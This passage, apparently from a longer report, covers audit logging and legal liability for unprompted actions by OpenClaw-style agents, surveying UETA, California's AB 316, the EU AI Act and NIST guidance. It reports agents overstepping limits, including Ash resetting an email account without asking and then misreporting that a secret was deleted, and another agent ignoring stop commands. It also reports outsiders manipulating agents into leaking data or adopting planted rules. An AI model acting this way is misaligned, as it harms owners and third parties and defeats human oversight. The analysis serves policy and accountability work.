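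All this requires support from the outside services. If the mail service accepts only a password, a credential agreed on by the user and the agent adds nothing to the mail log.

### Persistent agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI has described how it secures persistent agents like OpenClaw on its own systems. Trusted control-plane services manage the agents from outside, for instance by deciding what they can access, and Codex's sandboxing limits what they can reach while they run. OpenAI also uses automatic review, agent identity and observability (collecting enough data to see what a system is doing). In principle, this puts some controls and records beyond the agent's reach, which is what Ge found missing in OpenClaw.

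Lin reports that OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. RJ Marsan, an OpenAI engineer, describes one called Androidclaw that helps the team handle reports in its chat channels. Given a vague complaint that streaming seems "glitchy", it can find the cause, write a fix, publish it with video evidence and merge it.

That fix would be easier to audit than the plumber dispute, because a code repository keeps every version and the video shows the result. The auditor would still need to establish whether the complaint asked for a fix or only mentioned a problem, and who had allowed the agent to merge code on that basis. Marsan's account is an endorsement in a product announcement, so it doesn't show how often the agent misunderstands a complaint.

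OpenClaw Enterprise is meant to bring such controls to other organisations. Lin says that it adds governance and auditability throughout an agent's life, separates groups of users, and puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. Organisations can replace the model, the sandbox or the software that runs the agent with their own. The control plane is therefore the natural place for audit records, because a log inside one of these components might disappear or change format when an organisation replaces that component.

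Lin's announcement doesn't specify which events the product records, how long it keeps them or whether an administrator can alter them. In it, Lin promised a reference architecture within weeks and version 1.0 before the end of 2026. An organisation considering a pilot could test the logs by recreating something like the 3 a.m. email. An agent would send a harmless message through a sub-agent during a heartbeat, and someone who wasn't involved would then try to work out what happened from the logs.

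### What fuller records cost

A complete record of the 3 a.m. turn would include the plumber's email, other messages in the inbox and perhaps months of the user's conversation with the agent. Most of the people who wrote those messages never agreed to appear in an audit log. OpenClaw's ledger avoids much of this exposure by storing only metadata, so an auditor can't use it to see what the agent wrote.

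Metadata can be sensitive too. A record that an agent exchanged messages with the same contact every night at eleven may reveal a relationship even if it omits what the messages said. OpenClaw replaces account and contact identifiers in its message records with pseudonyms. Each identifier always gets the same pseudonym, so an auditor can follow a conversation. But the key for the pseudonyms is in the same database, so anyone who can read the database can test whether a pseudonym belongs to a particular phone number. OpenClaw therefore describes the method as correlation, not anonymisation.

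Stored transcripts can also reach people and agents who have no part in an audit. In an upgrade note, OpenClaw warned operators of shared gateways that agents with session tools could now, by default, read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. An employee who keeps a full transcript in case of a dispute might find that a colleague's agent has quoted from it. OpenClaw advises people who don't trust one another to use separate gateways.

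Deletion protects privacy but makes auditing harder. OpenClaw's command for forgetting sessions removes the memory entries it can trace to them, along with the search index and backups of rewritten files. If the user's partner had used it on the conversation about the boiler, the auditor might no longer find the memory entry that led the agent to accept the quote. The original transcript would survive, but the auditor would have to know which transcript to read. An append-only archive would preserve the entry but make it much harder to honour a reasonable request to delete it.

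One compromise is to separate content from metadata and let fewer people see the content. Anthropic does this for organisations that use Claude. Owners can export audit logs for the past 180 days, with chats identified by number and their titles and text omitted. Only a primary owner can export the text, which requires a separate export. An operator of OpenClaw could similarly encrypt the transcripts and give the key to someone who opens them only in a dispute.

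One agent's routine activity would fit well within the ledger's limit of 100,000 rows. An inbox heartbeat every half hour with five tool calls each time would produce about 576 rows a day, or 17,280 in thirty days, counting a start and an end for every run and tool call. Six such agents on one gateway would exceed the limit, so an organisation with a large fleet could lose records before the thirty days are over.

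Keeping the full text takes more room. At 4.8 million tokens a day and about four characters per token, the model's input would come to roughly 19 megabytes a day, or 7 gigabytes a year. A cheap memory card could hold that, and the text would compress well because most of it is the same conversation repeated. Logging also doesn't have to slow the agent much. In Ge's test of a complete four-layer system on 100 samples, the median delay was about 980 milliseconds, and all but about 18 of those came from the model that judged each tool call.

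Finding the relevant entry is harder than storing it. The user with the crowded inbox has 48 heartbeats a day, and most do nothing of interest. An operator could have the software flag every turn that sends a message, spends money or deletes something, then review only those turns. The flags should depend on the tool calls, because an agent's own summary may leave out one of these actions.

Someone who hosts their own agent can also decide to keep no records. According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, one setting stops new entries in the ledger, and existing entries expire after thirty days. Many operators will have innocent reasons to use it, such as saving disk space or keeping family emails out of another database. An operator who wants to hide something can use the same setting, or edit the code if the setting is locked. If the operator also runs a downloaded model, no provider has a copy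 of the input.

The auditor would then have only the mail service's log, which names the user. Outside services could require agents to have a signed delegation and a working log. As with a register of agents, an operator could evade the requirement by passing the agent off as a person, and honest hobbyists would have to do the extra work.

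## Who is responsible for what an agent does unprompted

Even with a complete record of the 3 a.m. email, the user and the plumber could disagree about who should pay the $900. A log can show that a heartbeat started the turn and that a standing order covered repairs under $1,000, but people still have to decide who is responsible.

In Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial, an outsider wanted the agent Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset the whole email account without asking its owner. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the data were still recoverable. Shapira and colleagues name five candidates for the blame but don't choose between them: the outsider, the agent, the owner, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted use of the command line, and the provider that trained such a pliable model. In practice,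 the agent can be dropped from the list because it owns nothing and so cannot pay.

### The argument that the operator answers for everything

The simplest answer is the operator, on four grounds:

1. The operator chose to run the agent.
2. The operator could foresee the kind of harm.
3. The operator could have stopped it.
4. Nobody else contributed as much.

The operator's choice is clearest with a self-hosted agent. MJ Rathbun's operator picked the machine, the accounts, the models and the task. But someone who installs a calendar skill containing hidden password-stealing code has chosen only to have a calendar read. Sometimes the person who chose is also not the one with the most to lose. An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop against company rules is its operator, but the mailbox and customer data belong to the employer, who had no part in that choice. NIST's *Back to the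 Future*, an August blog post, warns that an agent running under an employee's account can impersonate the employee. The firm may then be unable to prove which of them acted.

Harm is harder to foresee with a language model than with a script. In the trial, a researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody could have predicted from the choice of model which one would refuse. But for the argument to hold, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and an operator who lets strangers talk to an agent with full command-line access can expect it to obey one of them eventually.

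Testing can mislead even a careful operator. One agent in the trial refused to give an outsider a Social Security number from an email. When the outsider asked for the whole email thread instead, the agent forwarded it with the number included. An operator who had tested only the direct request would have thought the number was safe.

What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Before February 2026, hardly anyone would have expected an agent to research and attack a volunteer who had closed its pull request. Someone who gives an agent a blog and a combative personality file today has less of an excuse for not anticipating this. Since the reports of malware in OpenClaw's skill marketplace, operators can expect some skills to steal data, though they would not expect it of a particular skill with good reviews.

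Operators can nearly always prevent a harm, if only by withholding a credential, but stopping one midway is harder. The user was asleep when the agent accepted the plumber's quote, and Summer Yue had to run to her computer because her agent ignored three messages to stop.

Approval requests would give the operator a chance to step in, but NIST warns that people who get too many start to click "allow" by reflex. If one in ten of a year's 17,520 heartbeats led to a request, the operator would get almost five a day, some in the middle of the night. A model provider can also stop an agent by refusing its requests, and a platform can do so by suspending its account.

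The weakest ground for holding the operator responsible is that nobody else contributed as much. That is often true when an agent misreads the operator's vague instruction, but not when a skill steals passwords, because the thief contributed far more. It is also doubtful when outsiders give the instructions. During the trial, an outsider got an agent to save a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the outsider could edit at any time. The agent passed the link to a second agent unprompted, which let the outsider write rules for an agent they had never dealt with.

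Even if all four grounds hold, they support giving the operator the largest share of responsibility, not all of it. Suppose an operator contributed 40% to some harm, and a skill's author and the model provider contributed 30% each. The operator contributed more than either of the others, but together they contributed 60%.

Another argument, based on employer liability, would make operators responsible for everything an agent does unprompted. An employer usually has to compensate a pedestrian whom an employee hits on a delivery round, even if the employer hired carefully and could not have prevented the accident. The employer profits from the deliveries, can insure against accidents, and is easier to find than the driver. The operator of an agent also benefits from its work, so the law could make the operator pay victims first and recover money from others later, even if the operator could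 not foresee or control what the agent did.

But the comparison justifies only a rule about payment, and an operator who pays under that rule may have done nothing blameworthy. The comparison also works better for firms than for hobbyists, who may have no insurance and, like MJ Rathbun's operator, may be very hard to find.

### Developers, skill authors, providers and platforms

An orchestration tool's developers choose the defaults that apply unless the operator changes them. OpenClaw's developers turned the heartbeat on by default and put it in the same session as the user's conversation. Developers are also best placed to fix faults such as the lost permissions that the Trail of Bits audit found. If a fix takes them 100 hours and 10,000 operators would each need an hour to work around the fault, the fix takes a hundredth of the total time.

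The publishers' best defense is that they give the software away. Version 2.0 had hundreds of contributors, few of whom could know how strangers would use it, and the threat of lawsuits might leave only large companies willing to publish such tools. The MIT License also disclaims liability, though this binds the software's users and not a stranger whom an agent harms. The defense is more convincing for a volunteer who fixed a typo than for a foundation backed by OpenAI, Red Hat and NVIDIA, especially when a default setting caused the harm, because many operators never chose that setting.

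Someone who writes a malicious skill is easy to blame, but a careless author is harder to judge. For example, an email skill might archive everything older than 90 days. Its author may have stated the rule at the top of the file, and cannot know that one user keeps unpaid invoices in the inbox for a year. Blame should depend largely on whether an ordinary user could have noticed the rule before installing the skill. If it was buried in a script, the author deserves more of the blame, and perhaps so does the marketplace that scanned and listed the skill.

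One argument for holding model providers partly responsible is that an agent's unprompted actions can stem from the model itself. Ash's owner did not teach it to reset an email account to please a stranger. That tendency came from the model, and only the provider can train it out of the model. Shapira and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who compares AI agents with human ones. A firm can't watch everything either kind does, but it can rely partly on its human agents' duty of loyalty, which software doesn't have.

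Providers can reply that they see only part of what an agent does. The operator writes the personality file, chooses the tools and may switch providers in the middle of a job. If providers were responsible for every action, they would have a reason to read far more of their customers' private data. Once a model's files are free to download, its provider can't see or stop what agents do with it.

Some legal scholars would hold AI companies responsible under product liability, which covers defective designs, or unjust enrichment, which makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. Shapira and colleagues describe both as ways to make companies design safer products. Unjust enrichment doesn't suit a single incident well, because the provider's profit on the request behind MJ Rathbun's article was probably less than a dollar. It makes more sense for a flaw that affects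 millions of requests.

Platforms contribute to what agents do in different ways. GitHub hosted MJ Rathbun's account and could have suspended it, but did not tell the agent what to do. Moltbook's owners can change what thousands of agents do by editing the forum's instruction file, and to that extent they do part of an operator's job. They could reply that every operator chose to install the Moltbook skill and can remove it. A US law, Section 230, protects platforms from most liability for what other people post, but it may not cover the instruction file because that is Moltbook's own text.

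### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The plumber's $900 is first a question of contract law. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which dates from 1999, covers automated contracts, and every state except New York has adopted a version of the act. *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, gives Minnesota's official text of the section, and FindLaw has California's version.

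Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

The inbox agent's acceptance can therefore bind its user even though the user was asleep. If the plumber also used an agent to send quotes, the two programs could have made the contract while both people slept. But section 14 provides only that a contract "may be formed" this way. A party can't object that no person reviewed the agent's actions, but can still object on other grounds.

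The user's best remaining objection is that the agent had no permission. That objection fails if the standing order for repairs under $1,000 was in place at 3 a.m. It is stronger if somebody added the order the next morning, but the plumber can answer that the email came from the user's address and looked like any other. Courts often hold people to an appearance of authority that they created. The plumber had no way to check and has already paid for parts, so he probably has the better case.

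The uniform act's rule about mistakes protects people dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but not users whose own agent makes a mistake. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's agent can cancel the result if the agent gave them no chance to correct it. For example, a plumber who typed $90 instead of $900 and got an instant acceptance might be able to cancel.

Under the official comments to the act, the intention behind an automated contract comes from how someone programmed and used the machine. This was easy to apply in 1999, when a purchasing program might reorder paper whenever stock fell below ten boxes, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose programming consists of a request to keep an inbox under control. The drafters foresaw programs that act autonomously and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

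### California's bar on blaming the AI

California law limits the defences available to an operator whose agent harms someone with whom the operator has no contract. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not assert that it caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The definition of AI in *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law) covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, whatever their level of autonomy, so an OpenClaw agent clearly qualifies. The section has no exception for hobbyists or free software, so it can apply to an operator, to someone who changed the tool, and probably to its original developers and the model provider. The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to none (LegiScan, *CA AB316*), despite opposition from the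 industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". A person who sues for negligence still has to show that the defendant failed to use ordinary care, the existing standard for how people manage their property according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the fault.

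In a Californian court, MJ Rathbun's operator could not use the defence that the agent wrote the article on its own. The operator could still argue that the attack was not foreseeable, because no reasonable person would have expected a coding agent to attack a maintainer. The evidence for this would be much the same as for the barred defence. Unlike that defence, however, the foreseeability argument invites questions about what the operator did to prevent the attack, including why the agent had a blog and why nobody read the posts before they were published.

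AB 316 also bars every defendant from blaming the agent, but it does not rank their responsibility. If an operator blames a skill's author and the author blames the model provider, the court still has to divide the fault. A victim cannot sue without finding a defendant, and Scott Shambaugh could not have named one.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mainly imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Some fall on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a parent whose agent watches for school emails has no duties as a deployer.

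The most important duties here apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or grading students. Deployers must assign a competent person to oversee these systems, monitor how they work, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that answers a plumber is not high-risk, but one that sorts job applications overnight for a small firm probably is.

OpenClaw's ledger goes back only 30 days by default, so such a firm would have to export the entries every month to cover half a year. The Act's oversight requirement is less clear-cut. People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, in proportion to its risks and autonomy, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A manager who reviews the agent's rankings every morning may well satisfy this. But if the agent also sends rejections at 3 a.m., the manager can't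 stop them before they reach the applicants.

None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The EU AI Act largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not apply if the system is high-risk, if it falls under one of the Act's bans, or if people must be told they are dealing with an AI. OpenClaw's maintainers therefore have few duties for a general-purpose tool. A firm that turns such a tool into a hiring system can take on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a deployer. This puts the burden on whoever chose the risky use, though a small firm may know much less than the maintainers about how the software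 behaves.

The Act also doesn't settle who compensates a victim. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers the destruction of personal data, which might include a deleted inbox. It applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it would cover a company that sells a hosted agent but not an unpaid contributor.

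### Why the frontier laws reach few operators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are the best-known American laws on advanced AI. They barely apply to the cases above because they regulate the companies that train the largest models. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue threshold.

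An operator who runs OpenClaw doesn't train a model, and a home computer whose graphics card performs 10^14 operations a second would take about 32,000 years to reach SB 53's threshold for training compute. The maintainers of a tool that calls other companies' models don't reach the threshold either. OpenAI publishes Symphony, but its duties under these laws come from the very large models it also trains.

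SB 53 also mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. An unwanted plumbing contract or an attack on one volunteer falls far below that threshold. The two laws may still help indirectly, since developers have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither specifies who should compensate the victim of a self-hosted agent.

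### Voluntary standards

Official guidance deals with agents more directly than the statutes do, but almost none of it is binding. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026, supports voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research into how agents can prove their identity.

A related project has made the most progress on linking an agent to a person. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation that nobody could later deny, and how to limit an agent to the access it needs when no one can fully predict what it will do.

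In its response to a separate NIST request for information on securing agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, raised the problem of agents that log in with a person's credentials. It reported that private equity firms already run AI assistants this way.

The identity project began with firms because they have more control over their agents. Its initial scope excludes external agents from untrusted sources and leaves individuals' agents for possible later work. MJ Rathbun was both an individual's agent and, to matplotlib, an unknown external one. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are a harder case because a business has little control over an agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a human customer.

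NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its questions about identity, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference session on 10 November. Two smaller pieces of work came out in the autumn. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in its series on agents. But the main project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's own page, offers a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description among the steps to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write for AI.)

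Voluntary standards can gain force in other ways. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence what buyers require and what financial supervisors look for. A court deciding whether an operator took ordinary care might also compare the operator's setup with published guidance. An operator who gave an agent a permanent password for everything would then find it harder to argue that the risk was unknown.

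In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA came close to defining an unprompted action in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

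Whether an action was instructed is a separate question from whether the turn was prompted. A heartbeat that archives newsletters because that task is on its checklist is unprompted but instructed. If a command planted in an email makes the agent leak a file, the agencies also count the leak as instructed, because an attacker directed it. Yue's agent was prompted, but its deletions were uninstructed because she had told it to wait.

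The definition works poorly for outsiders who mean no harm. Suppose a teacher emails a parent, "Please ignore my earlier messages," and the parent's agent deletes them all, although its instructions forbid deleting anything from the school. The teacher is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the deletion counts as uninstructed. If a prankster had sent the same sentence to cause the same deletion, the deletion would count as instructed. The distinction helps in deciding whether to look for an attacker or a fault in the agent, but it is a poor guide to who should be liable.

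### Singapore and China

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. The government updated it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

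Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built the agents or got them from someone else. The firm would therefore be accountable for the analyst's weekly report that kept running after her job ended, regardless of whose name it ran under. But the framework is for organisations, so it gives little help with an agent that a private person runs at home.

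In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that badly configured OpenClaw installations could expose users to attacks and data leaks. It urged organisations to check what they had exposed to the internet and to tighten their access controls, but it did not ban the tool. In March, according to press reports, the authorities told state-run firms and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Such an order binds the workplaces that receive it and avoids the question of responsibility there by keeping the agent out, but it doesn't determine who pays when a private user's agent harms someone.

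### Gaps in the rules

| Question | Nearest rule | What it leaves open for unprompted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Does an acceptance that nobody reviewed bind the user? | UETA section 14 (binding in states that adopted it) | Whether the agent exceeded its permission, and how the other side could have known |
| Can an operator plead that the agent acted alone? | California's AB 316 (binding): no | Whether the operator could have foreseen the action, and how to divide the fault |
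| Must a person oversee an agent that works overnight? | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Private use, ordinary office work, and harm done before the morning review |
| How long must an operator keep logs? | EU AI Act: at least six months, for the same uses and from the same dates | Agents outside those uses, whose operators may keep nothing |
| Who answers for a tool's defaults? | EU product liability directive (binding through national laws, for products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Free tools from outside any commercial activity |
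| Whose agent is this? | NIST's identity project (voluntary, unfinished) | Agents that belong to individuals or come from outside the firm |
| Did anyone instruct the action? | The US agencies' definition of "uninstructed" (voluntary) | Requests from well-meaning outsiders, and vague standing orders |
| Who answers for a job whose author has left? | Singapore's framework (voluntary), alongside existing law: the organisation | Jobs on a private person's machine, or on one that several people share |
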